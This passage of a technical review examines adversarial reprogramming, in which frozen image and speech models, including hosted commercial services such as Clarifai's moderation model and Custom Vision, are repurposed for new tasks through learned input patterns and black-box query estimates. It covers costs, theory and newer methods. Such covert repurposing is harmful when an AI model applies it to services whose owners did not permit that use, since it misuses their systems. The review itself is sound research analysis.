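Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition, offered two models for screening out unwanted pictures. One returned two labels, safe for work and not safe for work. The other, its moderation model, returned five: safe, gore, drugs, explicit nudity and suggestive nudity. With Microsoft's Custom Vision, customers upload labelled images and the service trains a model for them without revealing what kind it is. Tsai and colleagues used it to train a classifier for 43 kinds of traffic sign, then reprogrammed the classifier.

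| Hidden model | New task | q | Queries | Accuracy (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai, safe for work | Autism | 15 | 12,800 | 64.04 | $14.24 |
| Clarifai, safe for work | Autism | 25 | 24,000 | 65.70 | $23.20 |
| Clarifai, moderation | Autism | 15 | 11,900 | 65.14 | $13.52 |
| Clarifai, moderation | Autism | 25 | 23,800 | 67.32 | $23.04 |
| Clarifai, moderation | Retinopathy | 15 | 15,200 | 71.03 | $18.24 |
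| Clarifai, moderation | Retinopathy | 25 | 26,400 | 72.75 | $31.68 |
| Custom Vision, traffic signs | Autism | 1 | 1,860 | 48.15 | $3.72 |
| Custom Vision, traffic signs | Autism | 5 | 5,580 | 62.34 | $11.16 |
| Custom Vision, traffic signs | Autism | 10 | 10,230 | 67.80 | $20.46 |

Each of the three Custom Vision runs made a single pass over the training images, which took 930 × (q + 1) queries at $2 per thousand. Ten passes at q = 10 would have cost about $205.

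Clarifai charged roughly $1.00 to $1.20 per thousand queries, and most of the runs on its models did not complete one pass through the training images. With 1,500 retinopathy images and q = 25, one pass takes 39,000 queries, but the run used 26,400. The low prices are for these short runs. Tsai and colleagues do not say how many queries it took to reach the higher accuracies on the free models.

For autism, the commercial tests used one set of 104 people, with no rotation. At an accuracy of 68 per cent, the margin is

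1.96 · √( 0.68 × 0.32/104 ) ≈ 0.09

or nine points either way. The differences between the three hidden models are much smaller than that, as are Clarifai's gains from raising q from 15 to 25. The rise on Custom Vision from 48 to 68 per cent is too big to put down to chance. Since these runs used random label mapping and accuracy at q = 1 was no better than guessing, the improvement must come largely from the program. A model that recognises traffic signs can evidently do something useful with brain scans after about 47 updates.

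The retinopathy results are less encouraging, because both runs scored below the 73.5 per cent that giving the same answer for every image would achieve, again assuming the test images resemble the full set.

The paper also gives two accuracies for its best Custom Vision run, 67.80 per cent in the table and 69.15 in the text. In a test of 104 people, 70 right answers would be 67.3 per cent, 71 would be 68.3 and 72 would be 69.2, so neither figure exactly fits a single test. They may be averages over several runs, though the paper does not mention any. The difference is only one or two people, much smaller than the margin of error.

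A more serious gap is that Tsai and colleagues do not report comparing reprogramming with ordinary use of Custom Vision. Anyone with 930 labelled brain pictures could upload them and have the service train an autism classifier directly. A support vector machine on a local computer would have done about as well as reprogramming, for free. The experiment showed that reprogramming a commercial model can be cheap, but not that it was the best way to spend $20 on the problem.

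### How much more is lost when data are scarce

In *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022), Zheng, Feng and colleagues later measured the difference between white-box and black-box accuracy for training sets of several sizes. They used the same two sources of eye and skin images, again ran ImageNet models on their own computers, and added AlexNet, an older network. They kept Tsai and colleagues' values of q. The table shows how many percentage points lower black-box accuracy was.

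| Task | Training images | AlexNet | ResNet 50 | Inception V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinopathy | 6,000 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Retinopathy | 3,000 | 1.08 | 1.19 | 0.57 |
| Retinopathy | 1,500 | 1.42 | 3.28 | 2.72 |
| Skin lesions | 9,200 | 0.36 | 1.35 | 0.34 |
| Skin lesions | 7,800 | 1.06 | 1.81 | 1.16 |
| Skin lesions | 3,900 | 0.96 | 3.57 | 5.75 |

White-box reprogramming was more accurate than black-box in all 18 comparisons. Its lead was usually widest on the smallest training set, with AlexNet on skin lesions as the exception. The largest gap was on Inception V3 with 3,900 skin images, where white-box accuracy was 74.4 per cent and black-box accuracy was 68.7 per cent. With 9,200 images, both were around 80 per cent.

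Black-box reprogramming therefore seems to suffer most when examples are scarce, which is the situation that is supposed to justify it. But the experiment does not separate the effect of fewer examples from the effect of less training. Zheng and colleagues always trained for ten passes, so a smaller dataset also meant fewer updates, about 620 for 1,500 retinopathy images compared with 2,500 for 6,000. Having fewer updates hurts training with noisy gradient estimates more than training with exact gradients. More passes over the small datasets might have closed some of the gap, but they would have required more queries.

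Getting this close to white-box accuracy on a paid service could be expensive. Ten passes over 3,000 images at q = 55 take 1.68 million queries, or $3,360 at $2 per thousand. Zheng and colleagues list only 134,400 queries for this setting in their detection tests, enough for one pass over 2,400 images. Even that would cost $269, more than ten times the cost of the best Custom Vision run.

All of these medical experiments had more than a handful of examples per class. Hoang and Hoang (2024) address the few-example case in *Few-Shot Learning via Repurposing Ensemble of Black-Box Models*. They send altered versions of each input to several black-box models and combine the outputs into new features for the target task. They report success on few-shot tasks built from standard benchmarks, but the method is meant for target tasks reasonably related to what the hidden models already do, and brain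 scans are not reasonably related to traffic signs.

### Malware and speech

Chen, Li and Wu (2022), in *Adversarially Reprogramming Pretrained Neural Networks for Data-limited and Cost-efficient Malware Detection*, reprogrammed ImageNet models to detect malicious software. They represented each piece of software as a list of ones and zeros showing which system functions it calls, and hid the list in scattered pixels of an ordinary photograph. The program was a faint pattern over the rest of the picture. Two randomly chosen ImageNet classes stood for "benign" and "malicious".

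They trained programs with and without access to the gradients. The black-box version, which has no access, tries 50 random changes to the program at each step and moves towards those that give more correct answers. Each method trained on 80 per cent of the data, between about 6,100 and 12,000 pieces of software. The accuracies below are in per cent, and those for ImageNet networks are averages over five networks.

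| Method | Windows files | Android apps | Drebin (Android) apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 87.7 | 91.2 | 92.5 |
| Small autoencoder-based network | 91.4 | 92.6 | 94.9 |
| Fine-tuned ImageNet networks | 89.7 | 88.6 | 91.1 |
| White-box reprogramming | 93.0 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| Black-box reprogramming | 91.6 | 92.6 | 95.0 |

White-box reprogramming beat the best ordinary malware detector by 1.5 to 2.5 points. Black-box reprogramming lost most of this advantage and beat the small network trained from scratch on the same lists by at most 0.2 points. The fine-tuned ImageNet networks did poorly, as they had on the brain scans, and were worse than a linear model on both sets of Android apps.

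Chen and colleagues ran all five ImageNet networks locally, citing the cost of querying online services. Black-box training took 20 to 25 passes over the data. Making 20 passes over the 8,000 Windows training files, with 50 trial programs tested on each file per pass, takes eight million queries, or $16,000 at $2 per thousand. Chen and colleagues recommend the white-box version to save money.

Researchers have also applied reprogramming to speech, where many languages have few labelled recordings. *From English to More Languages* (2023) adapts an English speech recogniser to other languages by adding learned values at the input and inside the network, which requires white-box access. It also cites earlier work that reprogrammed models for spoken commands, with the learned values mainly at the input. *Efficient Black-Box Speaker Verification Model Adaptation with Reprogramming and Backend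 Learning* (2023) adapts a black-box model to check whether a voice belongs to a particular person. This task is much closer to the model's original purpose than detecting autism is to recognising traffic signs.

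## Why does it work, and when does it fail?

A program works by changing which parts of a network respond to the data, which is possible only because networks are nonlinear. In experiments, reprogramming has worked best when the model was trained on large and varied data and the new task was simple. No one can reliably tell in advance whether a model will suit a task, and the mathematical bounds published so far are too loose to help. Little evidence supports the popular explanation that reprogramming works well with scarce data because a program has few values to learn.

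### How a fixed pattern can change what a model does

The linear model of Elsayed and colleagues has the output v·x + u·θ, where x is the data, θ is the program, and v and u are their weights. Suppose the data are two numbers, with v = (1, 0) and u = 1, so the second number does not affect the output. The new task is to determine whether that second number is positive. The inputs (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1) need different answers, but both give the output 0.5 + θ, so no choice of θ can distinguish them. Setting v to (0, 1) would solve the task, but v is fixed.

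Now add a unit that outputs the sum of its inputs if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise. This function, called a ReLU, is standard in deep networks. Let the output be

x₁ + max(0, x₂ + θ − 5)

Without a program (θ = 0), the sum inside the unit is −4 for the first input and −6 for the second, so the unit outputs 0 for both and the model's output still doesn't depend on x₂. With θ = 5, the unit outputs 1 for the first input and 0 for the second, and the model outputs 1.5 and 0.5. Although the program is the same number for both inputs, it switches on a part of the model that uses x₂. A deep network has a great many such units that a program can switch on or off.

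### When one program can suit every image

The same program has to help with all the images at once. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, worked out how far it can do so when its effect on the loss is roughly linear. For each training image i, let g_i be the gradient of the loss with respect to the program's pixels. Adding a program δ then changes the average loss by about

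δ·g, where g = (g₁ + … + g_n)/n

Every pixel of δ must lie between −1 and 1. The best choice is −1 wherever the matching entry of g is positive and 1 wherever it is negative. Each pixel then lowers the loss by the absolute value of its entry, so the largest reduction is the sum of those absolute values, the L1 norm ‖g‖₁. If g = (0.3, −0.2), the best program is (−1, 1) and the loss falls by 0.5.

This norm grows with the number of pixels and with the agreement between images. Zheng and colleagues measure the agreement by dividing the norm of the average gradient by the average norm of the separate gradients:

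r = ‖g‖₁ / [(‖g₁‖₁ + … + ‖g_n‖₁)/n]

If two images have gradients (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), the average gradient is (0.5, 0, 0.5), which has an L1 norm of 1. Each gradient also has an L1 norm of 1, so r = 1. The images depend on different pixels, so one program can work for both. If the gradients are instead (1, 0) and (−1, 0), any change that helps one image harms the other by the same amount. The average gradient is (0, 0), so r = 0.

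A linear model always produces the second case. Suppose it has two equally common classes and starts out giving them equal probability. The program's weights, u, are the same for every image, so the gradients all lie along one line. The program shifts every image towards the same class, which lowers the loss for images of that class and raises it equally for the rest, so the gradients cancel. In a nonlinear network, the effect of a program pixel can depend on the image, which makes the first case possible. The two arguments are compatible because Zheng and colleagues treat the loss as linear in the program but let its slope differ from one image to the next.

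They are also too optimistic in suggesting that r reaches 1 whenever the gradients are perpendicular, which is likely in a space with many dimensions. The gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, yet r is 0.5, because they have opposite signs at the second pixel. If every entry of every gradient were an independent random number, positive or negative, r would be about 1/√n for n images, however many pixels there were. For 5,000 images, that is 1.4 per cent. More pixels do increase the total reduction in the loss, provided that the model responds to them, but OpenAI's GPT-4o, for one, responds only weakly to programs.

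In practice, too, a shared program may not suit every image. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-specific Masks for Visual Reprogramming-based Prompting*, compared the loss on each training image before and after learning a shared program, and found that the loss had risen for some images. They then added a small network that adjusts the strength of the program at each pixel to suit each image. On a ResNet-18, this raised the average accuracy over eleven datasets from 46.9 to 52.5 per cent.

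### Fourteen tasks and a surprising failure

Zheng and colleagues began their analysis after failing to reprogram CWNet, a small convolutional network that recognised handwritten Chinese digits, to recognise the Arabic digits of MNIST. The program reached 19 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The task had looked easier than reprogramming a model of animals and objects, since both the original and new tasks involve handwritten digits.

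They then compared fourteen combinations of network, original training and new task, learning each program from 5,000 images with exact gradients. The table gives accuracy and alignment in per cent. Each row covers two networks, always in the same order.

| Original training | New task | Networks | Accuracy | r before | r after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Chinese digits | EfficientNet, AlexNet | 98.1, 97.2 | 18.4, 19.3 | 21.1, 19.4 |
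| ImageNet | MNIST | EfficientNet, AlexNet | 90.6, 90.1 | 17.5, 29.0 | 20.3, 18.8 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | EfficientNet, AlexNet | about 50, 46.0 | 13.5, 13.6 | 10.5, 11.3 |
| MNIST | Chinese digits | AlexNet, CWNet | 49.1, 45.3 | 14.5, 16.4 | 9.1, 13.6 |
| Chinese digits | MNIST | AlexNet, CWNet | 21.8, 19.1 | 92.1, 92.8 | 5.3, 4.8 |
| None | Chinese digits | AlexNet, EfficientNet | 28.7, 9.0 | 6.7, 6.9 | 6.4, 5.7 |
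| None | MNIST | AlexNet, EfficientNet | 20.5, 11.8 | 5.0, 4.0 | 6.0, 3.4 |

The small size of CWNet cannot be the whole reason for its failure, because the much larger AlexNet did almost as badly after the same training. On MNIST, AlexNet reached 90.1 per cent accuracy with weights learned from ImageNet, but only 21.8 per cent with weights learned from Chinese digits and 20.5 per cent with random weights. Zheng and colleagues suggest that even a large network learns only a simple function from a small, simple dataset, which leaves little for a program to reuse.

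Gradient alignment before training the program did not predict success: two of the failures had the highest values, both above 90 per cent. Before training, each digit sits in a blank picture, and the models put nearly all of these pictures into one or a few classes. The gradients probably agree because they all point away from the same wrong answer. Following them corrects a general bias, which is possible even in a linear model, but does not help the model tell one digit from another.

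Alignment after training had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy. Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, call this unsurprising and doubt that alignment could be used for prediction, since measuring it requires a finished program. Accuracy may also be the cause of alignment rather than its effect. An accurate program leaves only a few images with large gradients, and gradients cancel out less when averaged over a few images than over many. If the gradients were random, 100 misclassified images would give an r of about 10 per cent and 4,000 would give 1.6 per cent, without any real agreement in either case. The 2025 survey by Ye and colleagues still lists predicting how well a model can be reprogrammed as an open problem.

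The size of the program mattered less than alignment. When Zheng and colleagues cut the area for the program to about a twelfth, from 224 to 64 pixels on a side, AlexNet's accuracy fell from 90.1 to 76.5 per cent on MNIST and from 97.2 to 88.4 per cent on Chinese digits. Someone reprogramming a black-box model might accept such a loss, because the error in an estimated gradient grows with the number of pixels.

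Reprogramming fails on some tasks even when the ImageNet model is good. Cai and colleagues tried to reprogram three such models to distinguish 196 types of car, and no method got more than 8.3 per cent right. Adjusting the program for each image did not help. They conclude that changing the input is not enough when the classes differ only in subtle details.

### Does the model need any training?

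Elsayed and colleagues also tried reprogramming networks with random weights. On MNIST, where the trained networks had scored 95 to 98 per cent, five of the six random ones scored between 10 and 45 per cent. The sixth, a ResNet V2 50, reached 93 per cent. The low scores were puzzling, given how many different responses random networks contain. Elsayed and colleagues guessed that the cause might be something simple, such as badly scaled weights.

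Englert and Lazić found evidence for this guess. Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which use a recorded average and spread to keep the numbers passing through the network on a sensible scale. An untrained network has no recorded values, and the default settings in the software they used leave these layers with no effect. Englert and Lazić set the averages and spreads by passing one batch of 50 pictures of random noise through each network, and kept the weights random. The table shows percentage accuracy on MNIST for the four random networks in both studies.

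| Network | Elsayed and colleagues | Englert and Lazić |
|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 45.4 | 90.2 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 93.3 | 88.8 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 17.6 | 90.9 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 10.3 | 72.0 |

Batch normalisation may not account for the entire difference, because for these results Englert and Lazić also enlarged each digit to fill the whole picture and blended it faintly with the program, instead of placing it in the centre. They did not try any task as hard as CIFAR-10. Still, the results show that random weights do not rule out reprogramming.

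They also proved this for a simple type of network, which has k ReLU units and gives its answer by the sign of

N(x) = a₁ max(0, w₁·x) + … + a_k max(0, w_k·x)

The entries of each w are random numbers from a normal distribution, and each a is the same constant with a random sign. In the new task, each of the two classes has a prototype, a list of d plus and minus signs, and the two prototypes are exact opposites. An example is a scaled copy of its class's prototype in which each sign has flipped with probability ½ − τ, so a small τ makes the task hard.

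Some units respond to one class and push the output towards the right answer for it, while others push it towards the wrong one. The program in the proof leaves the sums inside the helpful units unchanged and lowers those inside the unhelpful ones, which weakens the unhelpful units or switches them off. Controlling k sums separately requires at least k adjustable inputs, so the proof assumes that k is at most d. It also assumes that d is large and limits how fast the scale of the data and the difficulty of the task may grow with d. Under these conditions, the expected accuracy can come as close to 100 per cent as desired. But the proof constructs the program from the network's weights, which a black-box reprogrammer does not have, and does not show that a search would find it.

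Training can also make things worse. Englert and Lazić considered the same type of network, of any width, after unlimited training in infinitely small steps. They assumed mild conditions on the starting weights and an easy original task, in which examples of the same class point in broadly similar directions and examples of different classes do not. Every unit then ends up pointing in one of two directions or fades to nothing. For a new task whose prototype lies on the wrong side of those directions, no program can have an accuracy above

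½ + ½ exp(−2dτ²c²)

where c is the cosine of the angle between the prototype and the difference of the two directions. With d = 10,000, τ = 0.05 and c = −0.5, the limit is 50.0002 per cent. Yet the task itself is easy, since comparing all 10,000 signs with the prototype and taking a majority vote would almost never give a wrong answer.

This result assumes that the reprogrammer decides beforehand which output stands for which class. The theorem no longer applies if the two labels are swapped, so choosing a label mapping to fit the data might avoid the failure. Englert and Lazić left open whether long training has the same effect on realistic networks. The AlexNet that learned Chinese digits fits the idea, but the success of ImageNet models shows that extensive training on varied data does not have this effect.

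### What the theoretical bounds can guarantee

Yang, Tsai and Chen (2021), in *Voice2Series*, reprogrammed a recogniser of spoken commands to classify other signals, such as heart recordings and readings from sensors. They also offered a general bound on the error of a reprogrammed model. They define a model's risk as the average distance between its list of probabilities and the correct answer, written as a 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The bound is

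target risk ≤ source risk + 2√K · W₁

K is the number of source classes. W₁, the Wasserstein distance, treats the model's raw scores for each example as a point. It is the smallest average distance that the points for source examples would have to move to match the points for target examples with the program added. The theorem assumes a one-to-one label mapping, a target loss equal to the source loss for the mapped labels, the best possible program, a known source risk, and independent draws of source and target examples.

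The bound cannot be true in general, though it is appealing because it implies that an accurate model will do well if the program makes the new data look like the old. Suppose the target inputs looked exactly like source inputs, and a coin toss decided the label of each. The two distributions would coincide, so W₁ would be zero. With a perfect source model, the bound would then give a risk of zero, even though no program can predict coin tosses. The Wasserstein distance ignores labels, so it does not measure whether each target class is matched to the right source class. The mistake is in a lemma that uses a distance based on the best possible pairing of points, although the examples are drawn independently.

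Even without this flaw, the bound would guarantee nothing for the models in the paper. The speech recogniser was trained on 35 words and had a source loss of 0.17, and the average distance, measured approximately, was 1.83. These values put the bound at about 22, but the risk can never exceed √2, or about 1.4. Yang and colleagues show that the distance and the test loss fell together while they trained a program on one dataset, and that the better of two speech models had a slightly smaller distance (1.83 against 1.87). The distance may be a useful rough guide, but two models are too few to establish that.

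Chung, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Reprogramming Demystified*, considered the earlier theory too rough and took another approach. They use the neural tangent kernel, which measures, for any two examples, how much a training step that changes the model's output on one also changes its output on the other. The values for all pairs of training examples form a matrix. If λ is the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix and σ a constant that limits overfitting, the training error is at most

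σ/(σ + λ)

times the error of a model that always outputs zero. A large λ means that training can adjust the outputs for different examples separately. For two inputs to a linear model, a program moves both outputs by the same amount, so all four entries of the matrix are equal and λ is zero. The bound then promises no improvement, in line with the linear-model argument.

Chung and colleagues link λ to the corresponding value for the source model, which would explain why better source models tend to work better when reprogrammed. They assume very wide networks, a linear output mapping and a source model that behaves like a kernel method. They also focus on training error and treat the difference between it and error on new data as nearly constant, although that difference is the main worry when there are few examples.

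The 2026 learnability paper by Ye and colleagues deals with it directly, for models that return only a label. Take n training examples and the program and mapping that fit them best. With probability 1 − p, their error on new data exceeds the lowest error that any permitted program and mapping could achieve by at most

4√6 · √( [log R + log M + log(1/p)]/n )

Here R is the largest number of different label patterns that the permitted programs can get from the model on 2n inputs, and M is the largest number of ways that the mapping can relabel one such pattern. The formula holds for any data, which makes it very cautious. In the experiment with rotated digits, which used four rotations and ten source labels, R is at most 4 and M is at most 1,024. The formula requires about 109,000 examples to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, an error within ten percentage points of the best, although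 the experiment itself needed about 50.

### Is it the small number of parameters?

Zheng and colleagues conjecture that reprogramming beats fine-tuning on small datasets because it has far fewer values to learn. That sounds reasonable when fine-tuning adjusts tens of millions of weights, but a program can still have far more values than training examples. The program for brain scans had 148,203 values to learn from 930 examples, or about 159 per example. Retraining just the last layer of a ResNet 50 for the same two classes would involve about 4,100 values. If the number of values were decisive, this more limited fine-tuning should do better than reprogramming.

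Cai and colleagues report results for both approaches on a ResNet-50, using a program whose strength varies by image. The table lists six of their datasets in order of the average number of training images per class, with accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | Images per class | Retrained last layer | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 40 | 90.9 | 35.9 |
| Textures | 60 | 67.6 | 41.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 70.7 | 49.0 |
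| Traffic signs | 912 | 77.8 | 78.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 90.1 | 81.4 |
| House numbers | 7,326 | 63.5 | 82.6 |

The program did worst where examples were scarcest, both in absolute terms and relative to the retrained layer. This is the opposite of what the conjecture would suggest, but the comparison is flawed because the flower and texture tasks also have many classes. The program had to use a one-to-one label mapping, which is a serious handicap when there are many classes.

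Another of their experiments comes closer to holding the number of parameters fixed. It compared reprogramming with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds small trainable matrices inside a network. LoRA had 0.60 million extra parameters and reprogramming 0.54 million, and both also retrained the last layer. On seven datasets of 128-by-128 images, average accuracy was almost identical, at 83.4 per cent for LoRA and 83.5 for reprogramming. On four datasets of 32-by-32 images, reprogramming averaged 90.0 per cent and LoRA 77.9, mostly because reprogramming did better on the house-number and traffic-sign datasets. Cai and colleagues attribute this lead to reprogramming's changes to the input, which can correct the distortion from enlarging tiny pictures to 384 by 384 pixels. Since both methods had about the same number of parameters, the advantage seems to come from where the parameters are.

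They also varied the size of the network that adjusts the program, from 7,203 to 6.2 million parameters, on 13,500 satellite images. Test accuracy rose from 91.7 per cent to a peak of 93.5 at 1.6 million parameters, then fell to 93.2. Overfitting eventually appeared, but making the network more than 800 times larger changed accuracy little. A direct test would vary the number of parameters with only a handful of examples per class, and none of these experiments does that.

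*Voice2Series* has small training sets, some with fewer than 100 examples, but its results support the conjecture less strongly than they first appear to. Reprogramming averaged 89.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 57.6 per cent for fine-tuning the same speech model. Yang and colleagues attribute the poor fine-tuning results to the lack of data, but the results on individual datasets don't fit that explanation. Fine-tuning matched reprogramming with 60 training examples of lightning signals (100 per cent each) and with 67 of electricity demand (97 per cent each). With 1,000 examples of hand outlines, it reached only 64 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for reprogramming. On a seven-class task with 105 examples, it scored 9.5 per cent, worse than guessing, which suggests a problem with the training or the input format. The two methods also received different inputs. Fine-tuning used each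 signal once, with zeros around it, while reprogramming could repeat the signal up to ten times, and Yang and colleagues reported the best setting for each dataset.

The one-pass results of Li and colleagues suggest a different explanation. If a frozen model's scores already separate the new classes, a few examples may be enough to learn how to map those scores to the classes, and the number of values in the program would matter little.

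## How have later methods tried to save queries?

Because BAR's gradient estimates are nearly all noise, a reprogrammer can save queries by searching fewer parameters or by getting a less noisy gradient from the same number of measurements. Three later methods, BlackVIP, ZIP and ZOMP, try to do both. ZIP and ZOMP do best with few queries, but they insert learned values inside the model, which an ordinary customer cannot do. BlackVIP needs only the model's input and output, but it takes far more queries to improve much on an untrained starting point.

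### Two queries for any number of parameters

In 2023, Oh, Hwang and colleagues, in *BlackVIP*, replaced BAR's estimator with simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which the mathematician James Spall had published in 1992. If L is the loss and φ the list of parameters, the estimated gradient is

ĝ(φ) = [L(φ + cΔ) − L(φ − cΔ)]/(2c) · Δ⁻¹

Here Δ is a list of random numbers, one for each parameter, Δ⁻¹ is the list of their reciprocals, and c is a small number that sets the size of the change. The reprogrammer measures the loss twice, first with cΔ added to the current values of all the parameters, then with cΔ subtracted from those same values.

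Two measurements are enough because every parameter changes at once. The difference between the two losses is a single number, and dividing it by each parameter's change gives an estimate of the gradient for that parameter. In the two-parameter example used for BAR, the true gradient was (−0.2, 0.1). If each entry of Δ is 1 or −1, then Δ = (1, 1) gives a measured slope of −0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1, so the estimate is (−0.1, −0.1). With Δ = (1, −1), the slope is −0.3 and the estimate is (−0.3, 0.3). Reversing both signs of Δ gives the same estimates. Neither is accurate, and the first has the wrong sign for the second parameter, but their average is exactly (−0.2, 0.1).

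The estimates are noisy because each parameter's estimate also contains the effects of all the other parameters, with random signs. These effects cancel on average but distort any single estimate. For entries of 1 and −1, the expected squared error is the same as for BAR, (d − 1)/N times the squared length of the gradient, where d is the number of parameters and N the number of pairs of measurements. Oh and colleagues instead draw the size of each entry from between 0.5 and 1, which makes the squared error about a sixth larger.

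So for the same number of directions, SPSA is no less noisy than BAR's estimator. It also needs two measurements per direction, while BAR measures the loss at the starting point once and reuses it. But SPSA measures each slope more accurately, because measuring on both sides cancels most of the distortion that curvature in the loss causes in a one-sided measurement. For a given c, the two programs being compared are also twice as far apart as in a one-sided measurement, so their scores differ more, which helps if a service rounds its scores.

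BlackVIP adds a correction step, adapted from a standard technique called Nesterov's accelerated gradient:

m_new = βm − a · ĝ(φ + βm)

φ_new = φ + m_new

The list m is the previous update, a is the step size, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the previous update to repeat. The method estimates the gradient at φ + βm, the point reached by repeating that part of the update. If the previous update was bad, the estimate tends to point the opposite way and undo part of it. Combining estimates from many steps also averages out some of the noise without extra queries.

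On satellite images, the correction raised BlackVIP's accuracy from 69.4 to 73.1 per cent. It made almost no difference (49.6 against 49.5) in a version of BlackVIP without a pretrained component. A follow-up paper, *Robust Adaptation of Foundation Models with Black-Box Visual Prompting* (Oh, Seo and colleagues, 2024), compares several estimators on an object-counting task. Plain SPSA did worse than the kind of estimator BAR uses, and SPSA with the correction did better than both, so the improvement seems to come mainly from the correction.

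### A small network that writes the program

BAR adds the same learned program to every image, while BlackVIP trains a small network, the Coordinator, to produce a different program for each one. A local encoder, a freely available pretrained model on the reprogrammer's own machine, turns the image into 768 numbers. The Coordinator joins these to 800 learned numbers that are the same for every image, arranges all 1,568 in a 32 × 7 × 7 block, and expands the block into a pattern the size of the image. The reprogrammer adds a weakened copy of this pattern to the image and sends the result to the hidden model.

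Training changes only the 800 shared numbers and the weights that expand the block, about 9,900 values in all. BAR's frame has about 37,600 values in the same experiments, and a full picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. The local encoder uses no queries, but it has to process every image, including new ones after training.

The 2024 paper also introduces BlackVIP-SE, which replaces the local encoder with principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions in which the training images vary most. BlackVIP-SE describes each image by its position along 98 of these directions. This leaves about 1,000 values to learn and roughly halves the computing time for a training step.

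Both versions are strictly black-box methods, since they send ordinary images and need only the model's scores. The experiments needed no label mapping because they used CLIP, whose classes are written descriptions. Reprogramming a commercial service with a fixed list of labels would still require one.

CLIP averaged 57.6 per cent over 14 datasets before any training. With sixteen training examples of each class, BAR raised this to 61.4, BlackVIP-SE to 63.5 and BlackVIP to 64.0. BAR still beat BlackVIP on some tasks, including satellite images (77.2 against 73.1 per cent). When Oh and colleagues used their estimator to train a plain frame with 69,000 values, the frame reached only 58.8 per cent, against 71.1 with exact gradients. The new estimator was evidently not enough to train a large program well.

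Cutting the number of parameters from 9,900 to 1,000 should reduce the squared error of each gradient estimate by a factor of ten, yet BlackVIP-SE was slightly less accurate than BlackVIP on average. Its simpler description of the image may have cancelled out the benefit. On handwritten digits with misleading background colours, BlackVIP-SE scored 55.7 per cent, compared with 66.2 per cent for BlackVIP.

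Oh and colleagues also trained the Coordinator with exact gradients, which shows how much accuracy is lost to noise when gradients are estimated. On house numbers, object counting and pet breeds, BlackVIP averaged 64.6 per cent with exact gradients and 56.9 per cent with estimated ones. Most of the difference came from house numbers, where accuracy fell from 60.4 to 44.3 per cent. With exact gradients, a larger Coordinator with 150,000 parameters reached 66.1 per cent, so the network is kept small because the estimates are noisy. Even with the small network, BlackVIP needed about 50 times as many training steps with estimated gradients as with exact ones to reach the same performance.

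### Learned vectors inside the model

ZIP changes CLIP's text input and leaves the image unchanged. Users normally describe a class in words, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP turns each word into a vector of 512 numbers. ZIP replaces the words before the class name with eight learned vectors, known as soft prompts, which need not correspond to any real words. That makes 4,096 numbers to learn. In *ZIP*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025) first tried prompts of different lengths. Eight vectors usually worked better than one with exact gradients, but usually worked worse with estimated gradients.

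ZIP keeps the eight vectors but generates them from far fewer numbers:

1. A fixed random matrix produces each vector from 62 numbers, which leaves a table of 62 × 8 = 496.
2. A product of three smaller tables, U · diag(s) · Vᵀ, replaces the table of 496. U has 62 × 5 entries, s has 5 and V has 5 × 8, for a total of 355.
3. A further 62 numbers, added to every column of the table, let the eight vectors share common features. The total is now 417.

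With five pairs of measurements per update, the error formula gives a typical error of about 29 times the gradient's length for 4,096 parameters, and about 9 times for 417. The number of parameters is not the only factor, since Park and colleagues found that a plain random projection with 417 parameters learned more slowly than ZIP's version.

ZIP reduces the damage from noise by clipping the estimated gradient. If the estimate is longer than √417, or about 20.4, ZIP shortens it to that length and keeps its direction. Park and colleagues justify this threshold by the standard deviation of the estimate, but the standard deviation also depends on the length of the true gradient, which the threshold does not include. Clipping nevertheless raised average accuracy in their tests from 58.0 to 62.5 per cent, although it brought little or no gain on house numbers, textures and object counting.

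ZOMP reaches much further into the model. Ghiasvand, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZOMP*, insert four learned vectors at each of the first nine layers of both CLIP's image encoder and its text encoder. At each layer, they build the two sets of vectors as

P_image = U · V_image and P_text = U · V_text

The table U has 4 × r entries, and the two encoders share it. V_image has r × 768 entries and V_text has r × 512. The number r, called the rank, controls how many parameters there are:

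9 × r × (4 + 768 + 512) = 11,556r

ZOMP starts with r = 1 and switches to r = 4 after a fifth of the query budget, which raises the number of parameters to 46,224. The new rows of V start at zero, so the switch does not disturb what the method has learned. ZOMP also uses a version of BlackVIP's correction step. Each update takes five pairs of queries, so a budget of 5,000 queries allows 500 updates.

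ZOMP averaged 68.2 per cent on 13 datasets, compared with 62.2 for ZIP on the same budget. It did so even though at full rank it searches 111 times as many parameters as ZIP, and slightly more than if it learned the vectors directly. Other tests by Ghiasvand and colleagues suggest why. Learning the 46,080 numbers of the vectors directly, with plain SPSA and none of ZOMP's refinements, already gave 65.6 per cent. Changing the rank added only 0.9 points, and keeping the rank r at 1 throughout worked as well as keeping it at 4 (67.3 per cent each).

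Most of ZOMP's lead over ZIP therefore comes from where it puts the vectors. On four of the datasets, vectors at the first layer of the text encoder gave 58.5 per cent, vectors at nine layers of that encoder gave 60.7, and vectors at nine layers of both encoders gave 62.9. The error formula measures only how far an estimate is from the true gradient, not how much a given step improves the model's answers. A step may improve them more when it changes vectors inside the model than when it changes the pixels of an image.

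Ordinary customers cannot use either method. ZIP needs an interface that accepts vectors in place of words and returns a loss, or scores from which to compute one. ZOMP needs to insert vectors at several layers of both encoders. Both are grey-box methods by this report's definitions, although ZIP's full title describes the models as black-box. Park and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT and Gemini do not accept such vectors, and Ghiasvand and colleagues exclude arbitrary hosted services from the scope of their work.

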